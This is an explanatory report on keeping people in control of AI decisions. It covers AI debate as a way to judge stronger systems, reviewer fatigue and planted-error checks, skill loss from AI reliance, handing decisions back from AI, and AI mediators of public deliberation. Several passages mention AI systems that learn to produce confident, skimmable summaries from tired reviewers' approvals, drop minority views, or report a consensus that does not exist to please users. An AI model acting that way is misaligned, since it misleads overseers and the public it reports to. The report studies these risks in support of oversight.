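Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, spending about 11 minutes on each. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. The mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with one adviser. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate was small enough that it could be due to chance.

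In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose obscure scientific topics and made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing.

Their preliminary results for groups favour having a board vote privately before any discussion. Combining several judges' answers after the debate, with more weight for confident judges, gave 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate first did not help (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

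Using AI judges as well would save time, but it worked less well. Weaker AI judges gained little from debate in most of Carro and colleagues' tests. When three copies of one model discussed a case as judges, a copy that was alone in having the right answer gave it up more often than a copy that was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used code and logic problems, found that debate helped AI judges only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. Under those conditions, one independent critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, and a single critique would also suit a board with little time.

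Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage in debate. The models in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) argued best for positions they themselves judged to be true. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that, in theory, a judge may need to inspect only an amount of the debate that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Going from a thousand pieces of information to a million would roughly double the checking.

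These proofs are about questions with a right answer. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) say in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the best existing method works for problems that split into sufficiently stable parts, which roughly means that small mistakes in the parts don't overturn the whole. Strategic questions often don't meet this condition. The case for ammonia ships might depend on fuel prices, future regulation and what rivals order, and a small error about any of them could reverse the recommendation. The proofs also don't cover how much risk the company should take, because that question has no right answer.

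### What developers must build and organisations must do

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that no single remedy is enough, because supervising AI agents weakens the abilities it requires. People who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice at the work itself and find it harder to stay alert. They begin to rely on shortcuts, such as treating fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy. If developers then train the system on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

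Their inventory of remedies gives separate jobs to the companies that develop AI agents and the organisations that use them.

| Who acts | Kind of remedy | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Friction | Reviewers record their own view first, choose when to see the AI's output, answer questions about their reasoning and confirm serious actions |
| Developers | Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do without approval, related actions grouped for review, automatic checks where no judgement is needed, clearer screens |
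| Developers | Monitoring | Tracking of review times, disagreements and requests for evidence; planted errors; audits of past decisions |
| Organisations | Training | Practice without AI, critical reading, noticing one's own fatigue |
| Organisations | Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, shared shifts |
| Organisations | Roles | Reviewers who know the subject, gain nothing from approval and earn rewards for careful work |

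Organisations also have to act on the monitoring results, for example by giving a break or retraining to a reviewer who misses planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measures. For example, a director who knows the company tracks review times can leave the document open over lunch to make the review look longer.

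Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. They partly agree with a second objection, that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but argue that no interface can fix a tiring shift or a bonus for fast approvals. The research on explanations supports them on this point.

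A third view is that well-aligned AI will make supervision unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on the preferences of tired reviewers could make systems worse. Their reply is convincing about current systems but can't rule out better ones. Even if a system were perfectly reliable, the board would still have to decide how much risk to take. The inventory is also a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole.

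### The board's day

Ten directors could use most of these remedies in six and a quarter hours, which leaves time for breaks.

| Time | What the board does | If the AI is far more capable than every director |
|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | Before opening the strategy, each director writes down the company's aims, the options worth considering and what would change their mind | Still records what they want, but their forecasts add little |
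| 80 minutes | Each director reads 40 pages, so that two people read every page | Finds missing topics, but few errors of reasoning |
| 60 minutes | Directors phone port managers, engineers and customers | Helps where these people know something the system doesn't |
| 45 minutes | Directors change the main assumptions and see whether the recommendation survives | Helps with aims, but the system may control the calculation |
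| 55 minutes | Two AI systems debate five claims | Designed for this situation, but unproven when the gap is so wide |
| 90 minutes | Directors vote privately, then discuss and decide | Combines their aims, but can't supply knowledge that none of them has |

The directors should choose the five claims themselves, and at least one should concern an option from their own notes that the strategy left out. Otherwise the system would determine both the content of the document and the topics of the debate. Two copies of the same model may also miss the same flaw, in which case their debate would not reveal it.

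The company secretary could plant an error, such as a fuel bill ten times too high, and correct it before the vote. If nobody noticed, the board would know it had not read carefully enough. Mitchell and colleagues point out that planted errors, breaks, audits and separate roles keep working when a reviewer's judgement is failing. But these measures can't make a reviewer more capable. A much more capable system's real mistakes would probably be subtler than anything the secretary could invent, so even a rested, impartial director could miss them.

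Real results don't have this weakness, because a ship can lose money whether or not the directors understood the forecast. The board could get some of those results sooner by ordering two ships now and deciding on the other ten after the first two have spent a few years at sea. It might pay more per ship and lose its place in the shipyard's queue, but it would have evidence that did not come from the system.

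## Could people take decisions back after leaving them to AI?

A handback, the return of decisions to people after a period in which AI systems made them, works only if people can still do the job. Once the first two ships are at sea, the directors might conclude that the AI system's strategy is failing and decide to write the next one themselves. If the system has written every strategy for ten years, they may no longer know how. A government that left its decisions to AI systems during an emergency could have the same trouble afterwards.

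### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes why people struggle to take back control of automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can, then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators' skills and their knowledge of how the plant behaves fade without use. After years of watching screens, a once-experienced operator may be out of practice at running the plant. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant on a normal day.

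The more reliable an automated system is, the less practice its operators get at taking over. An operator whose plant controller fails every week gets weekly practice, but one whose controller fails once in ten years gets almost none, and may then face a failure that nobody has seen before. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

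Operators who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A minister taking back an energy strategy could need months to learn why the current plan rejected nuclear power and which gas contracts are about to expire. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to monitor automated plants had once run them by hand. The plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

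### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The closest test of this worry comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to help spot growths. The system ran only on some days, so doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before it was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

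AI may not have caused this result. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes an outside expert who suggests that the extra work could explain the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which can affect how much they find.

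The study's figures give another reason for doubt. Doctors using the AI system found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than the 28.4% before it arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. If a change in patients or workload lowered detection both with and without the system, the remaining gap between 22.4% without it and 25.3% with it may just be the usual benefit of AI help. Or the doctors may have paid less attention on days without the system, in which case they might recover quickly if it were permanently removed.

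In a Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
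| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did reliably better or worse after using AI than before, once the researchers allowed for differences between patients. The results make a loss as large as the Polish average unlikely for the experienced doctors, although the two studies counted different growths. An editorial on a separate colonoscopy study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also found that study's results reassuring. But no doctor in the Norwegian trial did many more than 300 examinations with AI, and ten years of reliance might have a different effect.

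In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded brain activity in 54 people writing essays. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and a third used neither. Over three sessions, ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and struggled to quote essays they had just written. These results mostly show that people put in less mental effort while using ChatGPT, not that they lost the ability to write without it.

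Only the fourth session tested whether the effect lasted after people stopped using ChatGPT. Eighteen people returned and switched conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and some of their brain connectivity measures remained lower. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study like this needs about 159 people. They add that participants had already seen the essay prompts, which may have changed how they worked, and that the differences seem to reflect attention more than the ability to learn.

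### Learning a skill with AI help

There is more evidence of harm among people who are still learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews experiments that randomly chose which learners could use AI and then tested everyone without it. The review covers *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), on programmers, and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), on fractions and reading.

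| Learners | Test without AI | Result for those who had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school pupils practising maths | Later exam | 17% lower with a standard chatbot, no detectable loss with one that gave hints |
| 52 programmers using an unfamiliar code library | Quiz straight afterwards | 50%, against 67% without AI |
| 585 adults solving fractions | Three problems straight afterwards | 71% solved, against 77% |
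| 211 people with an AI assistant | Test, then another a week later | 0.27 standard deviations higher, with most of the gain lasting |
| 120 undergraduates | Surprise test 45 days later | 11 percentage points lower |

Only the studies in the last two rows are known to have tested people a week or more later, and they got opposite results. None of these experiments shows people permanently losing a skill they already had. The programmers, for example, learned less about a new library, but nobody checked whether their existing skills had declined. Their largest gap was in debugging. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, considers this a particular concern because people need that skill to check AI-written code.

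The fractions result may partly reflect lower effort. Participants lost the AI without warning, took the test immediately afterwards, and received the same pay whatever they answered. In an earlier version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues found a much larger gap (57% for people who had used AI, against 74% for those who hadn't), but they had accidentally removed more of the weaker people from the group without AI. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, though in the improved version this difference could have been due to chance.

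The harm seems to depend on what people ask AI for. In Liu and colleagues' improved experiment, most AI users said they mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But people chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Longer studies are also worrying, though less conclusive. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a four-week study in which AI improved people's accuracy while they used it, but their unaided accuracy did not detectably improve from one session to the next. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed a commercial learning platform for eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It links generative AI to less time spent on maths problems and less learning from them, but it had no experiment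 that could isolate the cause.

The evidence from medicine has the same gap. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools five trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these doctors detect more adenomas. It names their later performance without AI as the priority for research.

These results suggest that an attempt to take decisions back from AI is more likely to fail because new staff never learned the work than because experienced staff forgot it. An energy ministry could keep passing tests of its skill without AI for years after adopting it, then fail once the people who used to write its strategies had retired.

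### Why AI systems might return decisions

People might hand decisions over to AI because events are moving too fast for them, for example when a rival company is close to building a dangerous AI system. If the AI systems in charge had values close enough to people's, they could deal only with the emergency. They might slow AI development, negotiate agreements and postpone questions such as how to settle space until they better understood what people want. Once the danger had passed, they could return decisions to people.

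Human decision-makers may also be safer in one respect. Someone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run copies of it and rehearse ways to manipulate it, which nobody can do with a finance minister. Since people might take decisions back, it would be unwise to dismantle parliaments and ministries while AI systems are in charge.

A ministry that keeps its offices, staff and legal powers may still be unable to take budgeting back from AI, because its officials can lose the ability to write a budget. While AI systems did this work, officials would mostly answer questions about what people value and review the systems' proposals. Reviewing proposals gives no practice in finding the options, choosing between them under pressure and carrying the choice through.

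People may need experience doing a task to be able to review it. An official who reviews an AI's budgets could keep writing sensible comments for years after losing the ability to produce a budget, and as long as the AI's budgets were good, no failure would reveal the loss. Each good budget would also make it harder to justify paying people to practise.

The experiments support this argument only in part. In Shen and Tamkin's study, two programmers had AI write their code and then questioned the AI until they understood the result. They averaged 86% on the quiz, while the four who only pasted in the AI's code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, but the results suggest that an active reviewer can learn something. Having the person do the work and the AI review it may be better still. In a trial of 968 people that Fan describes, participants practised empathetic communication while AI assessed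 and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation. An official could similarly draft the options and have the AI criticise them.

Two mathematical models show how people could permanently lose the skills they need to take decisions back. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) assume that people forget skills they don't use and need some existing ability to learn more, and find that dependence on AI can then become irreversible past a certain threshold. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, accurate AI advice gives people less reason to learn, and the general knowledge that their learning sustains can eventually vanish even though the advice stays good. A ministry could not then recover the skills by hiring, because nobody outside would have them either. Both results follow from the models' assumptions, and neither model shows that this is happening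 to governments.

### How pilots keep in practice

Aviation has the most developed answer to Bainbridge's problem. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and its autopilot disconnected. The pilots, suddenly flying by hand, let the plane stall and did not recover. All 228 people on board died.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic systems does not maintain pilots' manual flying skills, and advised airlines to let them fly by hand when the workload is low. Its rules require airline pilots to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, or requalify. Since 2019, airlines have also had to give pilots simulator practice in flying by hand with unreliable speed readings and in recovering from a full stall.

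Bainbridge had proposed much the same for plant operators, who would take manual control for a short period each shift or practise on a simulator. She warned that a simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should teach general problem-solving strategies.

Almost all of a ministry's work is mental, and mental skills may need more practice than manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still control the plane by hand, even if they rarely practised, but they had more difficulty keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed.

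The comparison between pilots and ministries fails in several ways. A pilot knows within seconds whether a landing was good, whereas a budget's effects take years to appear and depend on much else. Engineers can use physics to build a realistic flight simulator, but nobody can simulate an economy as realistically. Landing by hand on a clear day barely affects passengers, while a finance ministry that ignored a better AI budget for practice could waste a great deal of public money. Governments also have no equivalent of the regulator that can ground an airline whose pilots are out of practice.

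### A test for a finance ministry

A ministry can still copy the idea of a regular check with a fixed standard. Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making. To pass, the organisation must keep human expertise, institutional knowledge and the means for people to deliberate. Boudreaux told RAND that there may be no clear moment when people lose their agency, which is a good reason to hold the test on fixed dates instead of waiting for signs of trouble.

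The test below is invented, for a finance ministry whose AI system has written the last five annual budgets.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who decides? | Twelve officials draft the budget, and six of them must have joined since the AI system arrived. The minister makes the final choices |
| With what records? | Tax and spending data, laws, contracts and the written reasons for past decisions. Officials may use spreadsheets and the ministry's old economic model, but no AI |
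| In how many days? | Twenty working days, with a surprise on day ten, such as a sudden rise in borrowing costs |
| To what standard? | The budget is lawful and adds up, the revenue forecast is no less accurate than the ministry's were before AI, and the minister can explain the main choices to a panel of retired budget officials |

The officials don't have to match the AI system, because the purpose is to find out whether the country could manage acceptably without it. The panel should ask which options the officials considered and rejected, since a team that only updated last year's AI budget could meet the first two standards without coming up with any options of its own. The ministry would have to wait a year to score the revenue forecast.

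Twelve people working for 20 days is 240 working days, slightly more than one official works in a year. The ban on AI would need enforcing. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though those in the second had been explicitly warned not to.

The ministry should run the test once before it hands its budgets to AI. Otherwise, a poor result later might only mean that its officials were never very good at the task. Their everyday work with AI can't replace the test, because it may not show how well they would do without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people consistently did better with AI than they did afterwards without it.

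How a team fails would show what to fix. If the older officials manage and the newer ones can't, the newer ones need to start drafting budgets. If nobody can find out why the system cut spending on roads three years ago, the ministry needs better records. If the team needs 40 days instead of 20, the country needs a law that extends the old budget until the new one is ready.

Passing would not guarantee that decisions return to people, since someone must also have the legal power to switch the system off and be willing to use it. Twenty days a year is also probably too little to maintain a skill, though it is enough to measure one. The ministry could give people more practice by having them write one department's real budget each year, using the AI system only to criticise their draft. If the result were worse than the system's own version, only one department would be affected.

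## Can AI mediators help the public deliberate without taking over?

Even if a finance ministry's officials can still draft a budget without AI, the public may have had no say in what the money is for. Consulting people well has usually been slow. In the early 2000s, Americans worried that the rules for allocating donated kidneys discriminated against older patients and overlooked how urgently some people needed a transplant. A series of public consultations, open to everyone affected, led to a new formula that doctors and patients widely praised. But the process took 20 years, as Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

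The political scientist James Fishkin attributes the difficulty to a conflict between including as many people as possible, giving each an equal voice, and having them think carefully about the issue. A referendum includes many people and counts their votes equally, but it doesn't get them to think carefully. A citizens' assembly gives a few dozen or a few hundred randomly chosen people an equal voice and has them study a question together, but it leaves out almost everyone else.

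An AI mediator helps a group of people find and word common ground. It might ease this conflict because it can read thousands of contributions in minutes. People still speak for themselves, whereas an AI delegate argues or votes on their behalf. But an authority that reads only the mediator's summary won't learn what it left out, so the mediator has a form of agenda control.

### Mapping agreement with Polis

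Polis, an open-source website, is an older and simpler tool. People write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. They can't reply to each other. The software groups people who vote alike. It then displays the groups and where they agree and disagree, as *Toward building deliberative digital media* describes.

To find statements that unite people, Polis roughly multiplies the shares of each group that agree. The invented example below has one group of 800 people and another of 200.

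| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a nuclear plant | 90% agree | 10% agree | 74% agree | 0.09 |
| Insulate public housing first | 70% agree | 70% agree | 70% agree | 0.49 |

An ordinary poll would put the nuclear plant first, while Polis ranks insulation higher because both groups want it. However, Polis records how people vote but not why. One person might reject the nuclear plant because it costs too much and another because one plant is too few, yet their votes would look the same.

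### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine works with people's reasons. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built it and presented it in *Science* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach understanding through discussion. The table shows how five people might use it to discuss whether their country should stop importing gas by 2040.

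| Step | What the participants do | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions | Each writes a short paragraph, alone | Generates many possible group statements |
| Simulated election | Nothing | Predicts how each person would rank the statements, combines the rankings and keeps the best few |
| First ranking | Each ranks those few | Combines the real rankings and shows everyone the winner |
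| Critiques | Each writes what they would change | Writes revised statements and holds another simulated election |
| Second ranking | Each ranks the revised statements, then chooses between the old winner and the new one | Combines the rankings |

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. It uses one language model to write the statements and another, called a reward model, to predict what each person will think of them. The researchers trained the reward model on rankings by earlier participants. Given a person's opinion, it scores each statement. If two statements score a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so a one-point lead means a 73% chance and a two-point lead means 88%.

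The machine then converts each person's scores into a ranking, which discards how strongly they feel. This makes exaggeration less useful, because someone who hates a statement can only rank it last. Suppose the statements about gas are "stop importing by 2040" (A), "halve imports, then review" (B) and "import while it is cheapest" (C).

| Predicted ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 |
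| C, B, A | 2 |
| B, A, C | 1 |

Only one person puts B first, but B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so B wins. If the preferences ran in a circle, as those of the three ministers choosing an energy policy did, no statement would beat all the others. The machine would then compare chains of victories, such as A beating B and B beating C, and rate each chain by its weakest win. This procedure, the Schulze method, considers every pair, so nobody can manipulate the result by changing the order of votes. According to the online explainer *Habermas Machine*, the researchers chose it because it resists tactical voting and because near-identical statements don't split each other's support.

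Even when the count is fair, participants can choose only among the statements the system offers. In their 2025 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system had no special mechanism to make the candidate statements diverse and only avoided exact duplicates. The system can also add ideas. When one group discussed compulsory voting, the winning statement proposed that the government encourage people to vote without forcing them, an idea no participant had suggested. A human mediator might have proposed the same thing, and the group was free to reject it. But the statement reads as the group's own view, so an official could easily assume that the idea came from the public.

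### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. The human mediators came from the same pool as the participants, so the result doesn't show how the machine would compare with an experienced facilitator. The researchers consider the machine's speed, fairness and potential scale more important than its lead over people. It wrote a statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

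Participants' views moved closer together after AI mediation. This did not happen in groups that only read one another's opinions, which suggests that the mediation mattered. But human mediators brought groups together about as well as the AI did. The changes were also small. Tessler said at a public talk in 2025, reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected. It is also unclear how long such changes last. In a different experiment, *Beyond argumentation*, people who discussed politics with an AI system moderated their positions, but only some of the effects remained a month later.

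The researchers measured how much weight the machine gave minority views by converting each group statement into numbers and placing it on a scale from "yes" to "no". If four people support a policy and one opposes it, proportional treatment would give the opponent about a fifth of the influence. The first statements were roughly proportional. After the critiques, the machine gave minorities more than their share, perhaps because people who dislike a statement have more to say about it. This extra weight could help a group find terms that everyone can accept, but it would mislead a minister who wants to know how many people object.

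Human judges found the machine's statements clearer than the human mediators' and better at presenting the majority's position, but found no significant difference in how well the two included the minority's position.

The final test was a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people chosen to match the country's population discussed nine questions in groups of five. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) reports that the assembly held three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without the expert testimony and fact-finding of a real assembly. On some questions, separate groups moved in the same direction. The same arguments may have persuaded people in every group, or the AI mediator may have pushed every group the same way. The researchers checked for the second possibility and found no statistical link between bias in the statements and changes in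 people's beliefs.

Members of a real assembly can hear a grid engineer explain why an idea won't work and change their minds. The virtual assembly had no experts to correct a mistaken belief that a group's members shared. An energy strategy developed through such a process might reflect what people want but be based on a mistake about what is possible.

### Is it still deliberation?

Several critics think the machine leaves out the most important part of deliberation. Palomo Hernández objects in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that participants take part only four times, writing twice and evaluating statements twice. They do this alone and in private, so they never have to defend an opinion to someone who disagrees. On this view, the process gives people a secondary role in producing agreements and combines their preferences, whereas deliberation should also let them work out what those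 preferences ought to be.

At the 2025 talk, Tessler conceded part of this by calling the approach "minimally deliberative". But privacy can help someone who would keep quiet in a room full of confident speakers, because they can write an honest paragraph anonymously. After the experiments, most participants felt they had influenced the outcome, and very few felt pressured to adopt a view. They often said they had learned about other people's opinions. That partly answers Henrik Skaug Sætra, who asks in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, whether people came away understanding opposing views. But as Sætra also notes, the study didn't measure whether they trusted or respected one another more. Trust and respect may matter later, when a town has to carry out a plan that some residents voted against.

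Palomo Hernández's second complaint is about who chose the questions. A language model generated them from examples the designers had written, such as whether horoscopes are good for people and whether to "further increase" corporate taxes. The designers then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive answers. So participants had no say in framing the questions, the first of the six stages of a decision. Palomo Hernández accepts that the machine doesn't require this, because a group could use it to discuss its own questions. An energy ministry that used it could let people propose questions on Polis first.

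He also argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, because it requires agreement. For Habermas, participants must be open to agreement but need not reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes a similar objection to another critic, Volpe. The objection is justified for the version used in the experiments, which wrote statements of what "we believe". Tessler and colleagues have since suggested that a statement could instead record what a group agrees on and where it remains divided. Such a statement would often be more useful for a strategic decision. A minister would learn very little from reading that the public wants "affordable and secure energy". It would be more helpful to read that people would pay more for security but disagree about how much more, because the minister would then know what remains to be decided.

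### The appearance of objectivity

Participants rated the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded in a May 2025 letter to *Science*, which MINT's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises. They argue that people may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its developers tuned the models. They call for research into whether seeing the system as objective changes what groups decide.

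The machine does contain many such choices. Somebody decided to count each person equally, to ignore how strongly people feel and to train the writing model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. A different voting rule could give more weight to the person who dislikes a statement most. Each choice is defensible, but none is neutral. A participant who knew that a human mediator had once worked for a gas company would read that mediator's statement with suspicion, but may have no idea what to be suspicious of in a reward model.

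Sætra warns that people may also examine a statement less carefully if they think it is neutral. That would resemble automation bias, although a group statement has no correct answer to measure errors against. Researchers could test Cohen and Kugelberg's worry by explaining the design choices to half the participants and seeing whether they rate or revise the statements differently from the rest.

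The 2025 paper from the machine's developers proposes showing people how the system expects them to rank the statements and letting them correct it. This safeguard would help most where the predictions are worst. For example, language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and a simulated election can't treat those people fairly if it gets their votes wrong. Corrections would not help against people who deliberately misstate their views to influence the result. It is still unknown how well this tactic would work, because nobody in the experiments had much to gain from it.

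### Who stays away when AI is involved

The participants in these experiments had already agreed to take part, but in a real consultation most people can ignore the invitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about this in February 2025. Each person read descriptions of six tasks from an online deliberation, such as summarising arguments or checking facts. Three of the six descriptions, chosen at random, said that AI would do the task, and the other three said that people would.

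| Answers above the midpoint of the scale | People do the task | AI does the task |
|---|---|---|
| Would be interested in taking part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expect the deliberation to be of good quality | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this gap an "AI penalty". Among the 761 people who had firmly refused at least once to take part when AI was involved, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as the reason, and 13% said they preferred dealing with people. The respondents were asked about a hypothetical meeting and didn't try an AI system, so their answers are only a rough guide to whether they would attend. People who try one may change their minds, but those who decline to take part won't have that chance. In a study that Tessler and colleagues cite, participants in AI-facilitated discussions on a Stanford platform rated them as highly as others rated human-led ones.

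Who stays away may matter more than the size of the penalty. The penalty was larger among people who saw AI as risky, and smaller among those who saw benefits in it or thought it could have human-like qualities. General attitudes to technology made no difference. If a government used an AI mediator to consult people about building data centres, those who distrust AI would be more likely to stay away, and they probably include many opponents of the data centres. The mediator could then summarise every contribution perfectly and still give the government the wrong impression of public opinion. Offering a version run by people would reduce this problem, if contributions to it counted equally.

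### From five people to thousands

In a group of five, everyone can check whether the mediator's statement includes their view, but with thousands of contributors, hardly anyone can check more than their own part. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that a mediator for a large crowd may produce short, bland statements, or even attribute opinions to the public that nobody expressed.

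Leaving people out is the better-documented problem. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising 3,000 opinions about ten public issues. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions in the input affected the results. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which argues for such tools, treats these as serious faults and recommends judging the tools by the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction. A system optimised for satisfaction could please everyone by reporting a consensus that doesn't exist.

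One proposed solution is to build a large agreement out of small ones. A thousand residents would join 100 virtual tables of ten, and the mediator would write a statement of common ground for each table. It would then combine these into ten statements, each covering ten tables, and combine those ten into one. Residents could compare their own table's statement with the combined statements built from it.

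This makes mistakes easier to find, but it could also hide a minority's views. Suppose 200 of the residents oppose a wind farm and are seated two to a table. Each table's statement might fairly give their objection one sentence out of five. At the next level, the mediator would receive ten statements that all mainly support the wind farm, and might drop the objection as a detail, which could leave the views of all 200 out of the final statement. To prevent this, the mediator could send the number of objectors to the next level along with each statement.

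The authority may not need a summary at all. A thousand opinions of 100 words each come to 100,000 words, which one official could read in under seven hours. A strategy that will last 25 years justifies a day of reading. An AI system could still help by grouping the opinions first, and the official would know from reading them if the groups made no sense. Reading 50,000 opinions would take over eight working weeks, which would make the case for relying on AI much stronger.

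### What happened in two official consultations

In February and March 2025, Warren County, Kentucky, asked residents what they wanted for Bowling Green and the surrounding area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part on Polis, contributing almost 4,000 ideas and casting more than a million votes. Software from Jigsaw, a Google unit, used a language model to sort and summarise the ideas. The county published the results and drew on them for its long-term plan.

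That is a large turnout for a local consultation, but the participants were volunteers rather than a random sample. On average they voted on about 130 ideas, roughly 3% of the total, so the software's choice of which ideas to show people mattered a lot. The consultation also measured what people liked without asking them to choose between a new park and a new clinic. Somebody still had to weigh the popular ideas against each other, which is most of what making a strategy involves.

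The British government took a more cautious approach with Consult, an AI tool that sorts written responses by theme. It first tried the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation, which had received more than 2,000 responses about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials also analysed the responses and found nearly the same themes as the tool. In October 2025, the Scottish Government introduced a bill to regulate the procedures.

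The comparison with officials is good evidence that the tool didn't badly distort the responses. It is weaker evidence that the tool picked up unusual responses, because two analyses can agree on every major theme and both miss a remark that only three people made. Neither case shows how much the public influenced the outcome. Scottish ministers were already considering regulation when they asked for views, and might have introduced much the same bill if nobody had replied.

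### How to tell whether people's input counted

People's satisfaction with a consultation is a poor guide to whether they influenced anything. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences of an issue, then displays these experiences beside predicted support for a policy. In an experiment with 181 people, those who explored the display saw the process as more legitimate and trusted it more, even though everyone encountered decisions that went against their wishes. This added trust is valuable if the decision took those experiences into account. But a government could also use such a display to make people feel better about a decision it had already made.

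Suppose an energy ministry asks 1,000 people how much more they would pay for electricity to reduce gas imports. It could find out whether their answers mattered by checking whether contributions are traceable, whether participants can reject the summary, and whether the consultation affected the strategy.

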